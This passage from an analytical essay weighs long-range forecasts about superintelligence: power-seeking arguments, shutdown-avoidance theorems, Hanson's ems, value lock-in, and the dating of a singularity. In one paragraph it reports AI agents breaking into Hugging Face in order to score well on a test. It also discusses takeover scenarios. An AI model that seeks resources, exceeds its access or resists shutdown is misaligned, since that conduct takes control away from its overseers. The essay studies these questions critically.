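Bostrom qualifies his forecast more than summaries of it often suggest. An agent with reliable advisers may not need more intelligence of its own, and one that emerges after its rivals may find that they already hold the resources. He admits that nobody fully understands how other superintelligences would change the argument. He predicts only what kinds of things an agent would seek, and expects its methods to be surprising.

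In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a one-off decision between any two actions, she is then just as likely to prefer the first as the second. Resources may be useful to her, but getting them takes time and effort. Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, even though being one would help him with many of his aims. If Sia only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to improve her own mind would delay the delivery.

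Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. To illustrate the third bias, suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another to a choice among three others. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, so she takes the second door three times out of four.

None of this amounts to a bias towards survival or power. Gallow points out that keeping a disruptive agent alive may leave more to chance than ending its life. However, his result depends heavily on the assumption that goals are drawn at random, which he grants for the sake of argument. Developers choose goals deliberately, such as proving theorems or making money, and more computers help with both.

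Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a different step. An agent that would benefit from power may not pursue it, or may not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AIs would lack such restraints.

Thorstad also examines theorems by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour keeping options open. Being shut down leaves an agent with one option, so most rewards favour avoiding it. Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave, in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If there are 96 such states and four others, the same kind of counting implies that most agents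 would go to Dreamland. One could object that a sensible agent would treat all 96 as much the same, but that would also mean that the number of options is a poor guide to what agents want.

Thorstad's evidence that AIs will have restraints is weaker. He asked the model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. A model's answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what an agent will do when it has a task and the means to cheat. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were only trying to do well on a test. Their break-in supports the forecast that capable agents will often seek resources and access, but not the much stronger forecast that nearly all of them would try to take over the world.

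### What competition would do

If many agents compete, a forecaster can make some predictions without knowing what each one wants, because agents that waste resources lose ground to those that don't. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) takes this approach furthest. It assumes that the first human-level machines will be "ems", working copies of particular human brains that run on computers, and applies standard economics, physics and social science to the world that would result.

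Hanson's central argument is that competition would drive wages down to about the cost of running an em, a computer emulation of a human brain. If an em costs $1 an hour to run and can earn $5, its owner, or the em itself, gains by making another copy, and copying continues until the wage falls to about $1. Most ems would therefore earn just enough to exist. Employers would want copies of the best workers, so Hanson expects most of the population to descend from fewer than a thousand people. The economy might double every month or so, and ordinary humans would live on their investments.

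Hanson also bases a forecast on the speed of light. He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human. A tenth of a second for such an em is a ten-thousandth of a second on the clock, and light travels only 30 kilometres in that time. Ems that wanted to talk without awkward pauses would have to live close together, so he predicts a few very dense cities.

The book's detail makes it unusually easy to criticise, which is to its credit. The economist Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague, objected that people would choose to copy unusually docile workers, so ems would be more like slaves than like the independent workers in the book. Caplan and Hanson thus predicted very different societies from the same technology. Hanson also assumes that engineers can't redesign emulated brains very much. If they can, competition should favour minds that are cheaper to run and less human,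 and many of his inferences from human psychology would no longer apply.

If a forecast needs twenty independent assumptions and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 12 percent. The first assumption of *The Age of Em* already looks doubtful, since the leading AI systems of 2026 came from training neural networks and not from scanning brains. The book's argument about wages survives without that assumption, because it applies to any worker that can be copied cheaply, but most of its predictions about em friendships and em cities do not.

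Hanson's conditional forecast describes what would follow if ems (brain emulations) came first and competed with little regulation. It could be excellent even if that never happens. An unconditional forecast has to include the chance that the condition is false. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that the pay of copyable workers will fall to their running costs if many agents compete freely, and 20 percent sure that it will otherwise. If free competition has an even chance, your unconditional forecast is 55 percent. Quoting the 90 percent without its condition would overstate how likely you think the fall in pay is.

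Conditional forecasts are still useful, especially to anyone who can affect the condition. *The Future of Humanity* cites Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz's argument that people can prepare for the future without predicting it accurately, by building up knowledge to act on. The essay says it is misguided to give up prediction altogether. Much of the disagreement disappears if the predictions are conditional, because knowledge helps people act only if it gives them some idea of what their actions will lead to.

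### If one set of values wins

Under competition, a forecaster can ignore agents' goals, but those goals matter most once the agents have enough power to achieve them. Bostrom called the resulting idea the "track hypothesis" in *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997) and repeated it in his 1998 comment on Vinge. It holds that civilisations like ours have only one or a few possible long-term courses, and that a civilisation that starts along one will probably stay on it.

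He argues that technology increases people's power to make the world fit their desires. Eventually it also lets them change the desires themselves, for example with drugs. People would then choose their desires according to higher-order desires, meaning desires about what to want. If the most powerful agents have only a few different higher-order desires, the world could settle into only a few states.

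Bostrom imagines two religions, either of which might come to dominate a civilisation. Whichever wins uses technology to hold its followers and convert everyone else, and then fills the cosmos with giant spinning prayer wheels. A forecaster who couldn't say which religion would win could still predict the prayer wheels. His more serious candidates for the final outcome include as much pleasure as possible, the deepest possible experiences, and reproduction for its own sake. He adds annihilation, which could happen even if nobody wants it.

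He said the list came "out of the hat", and the argument works only if the list is short, but values might not fall into a few kinds. Several groups might also share power and settle on a compromise that none of them would have chosen, and there are far more possible compromises than pure values.

Bostrom thought in 1998 that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. That now looks optimistic, because developers can't be sure what goals their training produces. A mistake could lead to a future that nobody had considered. Even a forecaster who knew which value would prevail might not know what it required. For example, it is hard to say what arrangement of matter would produce the most pleasure.

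### How a singleton could make history easier to predict

Ordinary history is hard to predict partly because nobody controls it. Leaders die, children reject their parents' beliefs, and rivals may invent new weapons. A singleton, which no rival could threaten, might remove many of these causes of change, and Bostrom thought it might last forever.

The result is usually called lock-in. One definition in *What is lock-in?* explicitly links lock-in to forecasting: a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel defines value lock-in as an AGI singleton whose values do not change.

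*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that values could be locked in for the very long term. It argues that AGI would let people preserve a detailed statement of values without losing any information, and build institutions that pursued those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. Such an institution would also need enough power to defend itself, which it might have if most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to create it.

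The first part of the argument is that machines can preserve information by comparing copies of it. Suppose each stored copy of a digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and a machine compares the copies every year and resets them all to the majority value. With three copies, the majority will be wrong roughly once in 330,000 years. With nine, it will be wrong roughly once in eight trillion years. No human tradition has comparable protection, because each generation learns its values from the last and nobody can restore the original.

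An institution's founding documents need interpreting, and their meaning can change greatly while the text stays the same, as has happened with constitutions in court. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing minds as well as documents. The institution could keep AI systems, or emulations of its founders, exactly as they were at the start, and run fresh copies whenever a hard question arose. It could also use many AIs to check one another and reset any whose goals had drifted.

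The arguments about goals agree most closely on goal preservation. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to protect their goals, and even Gallow's Sia, whose goals are chosen at random, tends to do so. But an agent might delete part of a goal that takes too many resources to store, or adopt a new goal to convince others that it will keep a bargain, though a singleton would have less need to convince anyone.

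Holden Karnofsky, who had made lock-in part of his case that this century may be the most important ever, later listed it among that case's weak points. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". There are several reasons for doubt:

- **New questions.** A stored founder may have no settled opinion about a kind of mind that didn't exist when the institution began. Its answer might then depend on how somebody put the question, and whoever chose the wording would have some power over the result.
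- **Distance.** Colonies light years apart can't compare copies or settle disputes quickly. Each would have to enforce the values by itself, and one that changed could arm itself before the others found out.
- **Trust in the machines.** The scheme needs AIs whose goals reliably stay what their makers intended. Developers in 2026 don't know how to guarantee that. An AI with unintended goals might lock those in instead.
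- **Tiny risks.** To have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, an institution must keep its risk of failing below about one in ten million a year, including risks nobody has imagined.

The last objection seems the hardest to answer, since nobody can test in advance whether an institution will last a million years. But the proposal doesn't need every part to last that long. It only needs parts to be repaired faster than they fail, and digital copying makes that far easier than it has ever been.

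Stable values don't always make events predictable. A singleton might lock in a commitment to free debate, and the results of that debate could surprise everyone. A singleton whose goal was to make as many paperclips as possible would be much easier to forecast.

Lock-in would therefore help forecasters most after it had happened. Suppose that four sets of values are equally likely to win, that there is a 40 percent chance of lock-in, and that locked-in values have a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years. Someone who saw which set had been locked in could predict with 90 percent confidence that it would last that long. Someone forecasting today could give each set only a 9 percent chance of being locked in and lasting that long.

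### How much confidence each kind deserves

The forecasts below run roughly from most to least reliable. The ranking is a judgment, and its lower half is more debatable.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No signals faster than light, no endless exponential growth in resources, no solution to problems proved unsolvable | Present physics, or a correct proof | Very high, but it mostly says what won't happen |
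| Capable agents tend to protect their goals and often seek useful resources | Agents have fairly stable goals, and resources are worth their cost | Moderate as a tendency, low for any particular agent |
| Pay for copyable workers falls towards their running costs | Cheap copying and free competition | Fairly high if the assumptions hold, moderate otherwise |
| A singleton's values last for millions of years | A secure singleton with reliable AI and a wish to keep its values | Moderate if the assumptions hold, low otherwise |
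| The future has only a few possible end states | Powerful agents have few basic values and don't compromise | Low |
| Daily life in a world of ems, or which values will win | A long chain of assumptions, or knowledge of who will hold power | Very low |

Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would spread through space deserves moderate confidence. It assumes only that the agent can use more resources and that self-replicating probes are cheap, and many different goals would favour expansion. But the prediction would be false if a singleton preferred to stay at home and could stop everyone else from leaving.

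## Can the date of a singularity be forecast?

The idea of a singularity does not imply a date. Someone could be certain that superintelligence is coming and that progress will then be extremely fast, and still have no reason to prefer 2030 to 2300. A forecaster has to extend a trend, run a model or make a judgement to get a year, and most published dates combine the three.

### Doomsday on a Friday

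One dated singularity has already come due. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and fitted a formula to them, in which t is the year:

population = 1.79 × 10^11 ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

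As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator shrinks to zero and the population goes to infinity. The paper predicted that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. The exact day, November 13, was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the date had an error bound of five and a half years either way.

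The formula rested on a serious argument that because people can communicate, a larger population can cooperate better against nature, so its percentage growth rate rises with its size. This is the equation dA/dt = kA^p with p about 2. Each doubling takes roughly half the time left. From 1960, with 67 years to go, the next three doublings would take about 34, 17 and 8 years.

The formula fitted the past well, with a typical error of about 7 percent. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. All of these estimates rely on data from before 1960, so their convergence on a date is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

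The table compares the formula's results for the start of each year with the figures in the World Bank's *Population, Total for World*. Actual growth is the rise over the following year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth the formula needs (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.68 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
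| 1994 | 5.64 | 5.65 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| 2020 | 26.56 | 7.85 | 14.4 | 0.8 |

In 1994 the formula gave almost exactly the right population, but the forecast was already hopeless because the population was growing at half the rate the formula required. Population had run ahead of the formula through the 1970s and 1980s, and a 1987 follow-up to the paper, listed on Stuart Umpleby's website, was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The total was ahead that year, but it was growing by about 1.8 percent, and the formula required 2.5 percent.

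The growth rate showed the problem much earlier. According to the World Bank's *Population Growth for World*, it reached 2.1 percent in 1963 and stayed close to that level for the rest of the decade, although the formula predicted that it would keep rising. By the mid-1970s it had fallen below the predicted rate. The total didn't show the problem for another twenty years because it still included the extra people from the fast growth of the 1960s.

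Cohen said the 1960 forecast failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children, an omission that also spoiled Kremer's population model. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that the link between population and growth weakened in the mid-1960s, a few years after the paper came out. By the 1980s, people in rich countries were having too few children to replace themselves, and birth rates in poorer countries were falling too.

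Demographers objected at once that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. From the middle of 2025, the formula required it to double faster than that. Pregnancy limits how short a human generation can be, and training time may do the same for AI. One critic, Harold Dorn, expected the forecast to set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). He was wrong, because for about two decades the formula did better than conventional forecasts, which kept underestimating population growth. That did not make its date reliable.

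Better data would not have fixed the forecast either. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko re-examined the question using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that this kind of explosive growth began only around 1700, not two thousand years ago, yet the curve since then still points to a singularity in 2030. The date the curve gives is fairly stable. The economist Javier Birchenall, quoted by Slashdot, warns forecasters against "extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances".

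Von Foerster didn't believe in the 2026 date himself. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported this when the paper appeared. A scientist who discussed the paper with him recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to assume that the rules of growth stay fixed, and to persuade people to control population themselves. The paper described what would happen if humanity kept growing as it had for two millennia, but growth did not continue that way.

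### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. He gave no exact probability, so it is hard to judge how badly the miss reflects on him. It would count heavily against him if he meant 95 percent, but only slightly if he meant 55 percent.

Vinge was more careful because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising success in thirty years for the past thirty years. A forecast like that can be repeated forever, so Vinge added calendar dates and said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. But he also wrote in 1993 that people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" within thirty years, a sentence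 reproduced in History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*. That deadline passed in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence of the general kind he had in mind. The prediction could be counted as correct if fast enough chips qualify as the "means", but almost any prediction could be defended with a reading that generous.

Vinge also listed symptoms of an approaching singularity. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs until it caused true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. AI has taken over much of the coding at AI companies, which fits the first symptom. But the symptoms are hard to score without numbers, since a believer could have found some of them in any decade since the computer arrived.

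Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is still nineteen years away. He reached it by extending trends in computing, but a trend alone does not determine which point on the curve counts as the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he chose the point where the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Most people would also find a million times startling. If capacity doubled every year, that lower threshold would be reached ten years earlier, in 2035, on the same evidence.

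Kurzweil also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a typed conversation that judges could not tell from a person's. If that happens, it would be some evidence that he forecasts AI well, but it would do little to support his 2045 date for the singularity, which depends on the trend continuing for another sixteen years.

### From faster coding to a date

The best-known recent date is in the title of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes AI taking over all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, the date by which he thought the chances were even. They wanted a story as plausible as its detail allowed, and accepted that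 detail makes any particular story less likely. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, they later had to correct press reports by saying that they had never been confident of AGI in 2027.

Their later forecasts come from the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, explains a simple version of the calculation. It starts with the speed-up that AI gives to human coders. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the useful quantity is the speed-up minus 1, and the method assumes that this doubles at a steady pace:

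time to go = doubling time × log₂[(target speed-up − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the estimates | Time to go | Arrival |
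|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Target speed-up of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present speed-up of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |

The target is hard to set because nobody has seen an Automated Coder, but it matters least of the inputs. Evidence for the present speed-up is poor, although this should be the easiest input to measure. A METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because developers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast. Kokotajlo chose a number between the METR and Anthropic figures.

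The full model also includes growth in computing power and AI's contribution to research. Since August it has included the time needed to retrain a model before anyone can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. There are two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder. The other uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company would be earning when it had just reached the milestone.

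All three routes gave Kokotajlo basically the same answer, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason, because he guessed the inputs to all three. According to the update, he and his colleagues may also have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed what they already thought, and Lifland had looked at the results of the simple calculation before he settled his own estimates.

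### How the dates have moved

The forecasts have changed substantially within a year. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Both moved their medians slightly earlier again in August. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a further milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point where a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo had previously expected this milestone soonest, and he had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

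The main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. But in August, when the same group compared the scenario with events, AI's contribution to research speed was much further behind schedule than most of the other measures. The estimate went from well behind schedule to five months early in one season, so AI's contribution is either changing very fast or very hard to measure, and probably both. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the old one.

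Honest forecasts should move in both directions, as these have, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. But dates that shift by a year or more because of one new report need wide margins. In August, Brendan Halstead widened them by lowering the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from about 70 percent to 60, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 percent to 80, partly to allow for problems that nobody had thought of yet.

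The near-term predictions in *AI 2027* have done fairly well for such a detailed scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70 to 90 percent. At 75 percent, a step that takes a year in the scenario takes sixteen months in reality. The grade depends on the averaging method, since the February figure would have been 75 or 84 percent if they had counted each prediction separately instead of by category.

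Among its qualitative predictions, the scenario was right that early 2026 would center on the automation of coding, and nearly right that Chinese models would be about six months behind. It was wrong that China would by now have merged its leading AI projects into one national effort. It also overestimated how well the leading companies would protect themselves against intruders and how much attention the public would pay to AI. Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded the scenario themselves, so their assessment warrants some caution, though they list their misses openly.

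A forecaster who is right about coding in 2026 has shown some understanding of how AI gets better at coding, but this doesn't test the most important part of the scenario, which is the step from an automated coder to superintelligence. That step depends on the returns to research done without human involvement, which nobody has yet observed.

### What surveys and tournaments add

Surveying many experts avoids dependence on one team's guesses, but the answers depend heavily on how the question is framed. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047 that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should be no later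 than the first, but it was 69 years later.

A similar survey a year earlier had given a median of 2060 for the question about tasks, so the date moved thirteen years closer, to 2047, in a single year. Both surveys came before AI agents wrote most of the code at the leading companies, and neither median is a good guide to what researchers think in December 2026. The surveys also asked about machines that can replace human workers, and a respondent could expect those in 2047 without ever expecting a singularity.

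People with proven forecasting skill have not done obviously better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included "superforecasters", who have excellent records of forecasting events such as elections and wars. They gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI specialists who took part gave it 8.6 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

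Good expected too much too soon, while the superforecasters expected too little, at least on this question. Because the errors run in opposite directions, forecasters can't correct for them by shifting every estimate the same way. Nobody has a track record of forecasting singularities, and a record on nearer milestones is only a partial substitute.

### A date that can fail

A forecaster can replace a failed date with a later one by fitting the curve again. Suppose someone had kept von Foerster's formula but moved doomsday to match the actual population each time they checked. In both 1960 and 1980 they would have put it in 2021, but in 2000 they would have put it in 2030, and in 2025 in 2047. The date would have slipped by 17 years in the last 25. The same check works for AI. If a group's median date moves about a year later every year, its forecast no longer indicates when to expect the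 event.

However, a forecaster can reasonably move a date once. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent chance to 2027, 20 percent to 2028 and 30 percent to later or never. If 2027 passes without the event, the remaining chances must be rescaled to total 100 percent, so 2028 rises to 40 percent. But the miss should make the forecaster's theory less credible. Suppose two theories seem equally likely at first, and one gives an 80 percent chance that the event happens by the deadline while the other gives 10 percent. After a miss, the probability that the first theory is right falls from 50 percent to about 18 percent. After three separate misses of the same kind, it is about 1 percent, and a forecaster would need a very good reason to keep using the theory.

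The most common excuse for a missed forecast will probably be that somebody slowed development down. The AI Futures forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is reasonable, since a government ban would not show that the model was wrong about technology. But it could excuse any miss unless the forecasters say beforehand what counts as a slowdown. A year-long national halt to large training runs clearly should count, but a two-week pause at one company should not.

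Forecasts can also fail before their final date. Kokotajlo's August estimates imply that AI should make coders about six times as fast by August 2027. If careful measurements then find only a threefold speed-up, his date of May 2028 will already look unlikely, as von Foerster's did once the growth rate stopped rising. This test would need better measurements than today's, which put the speed-up anywhere from barely above 1 to 4 times.

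A missed date may show only that automation came late. If AI did nearly all AI research for several years, with plenty of computers for experiments, and progress still did not speed up, that would be stronger evidence against an intelligence explosion. If progress did speed up, the result would be less conclusive, because a few years of acceleration can't show that growth is singular. If someone predicts that a singularity will happen one day but gives no date or mechanism, nothing observed in their lifetime could count against the prediction.
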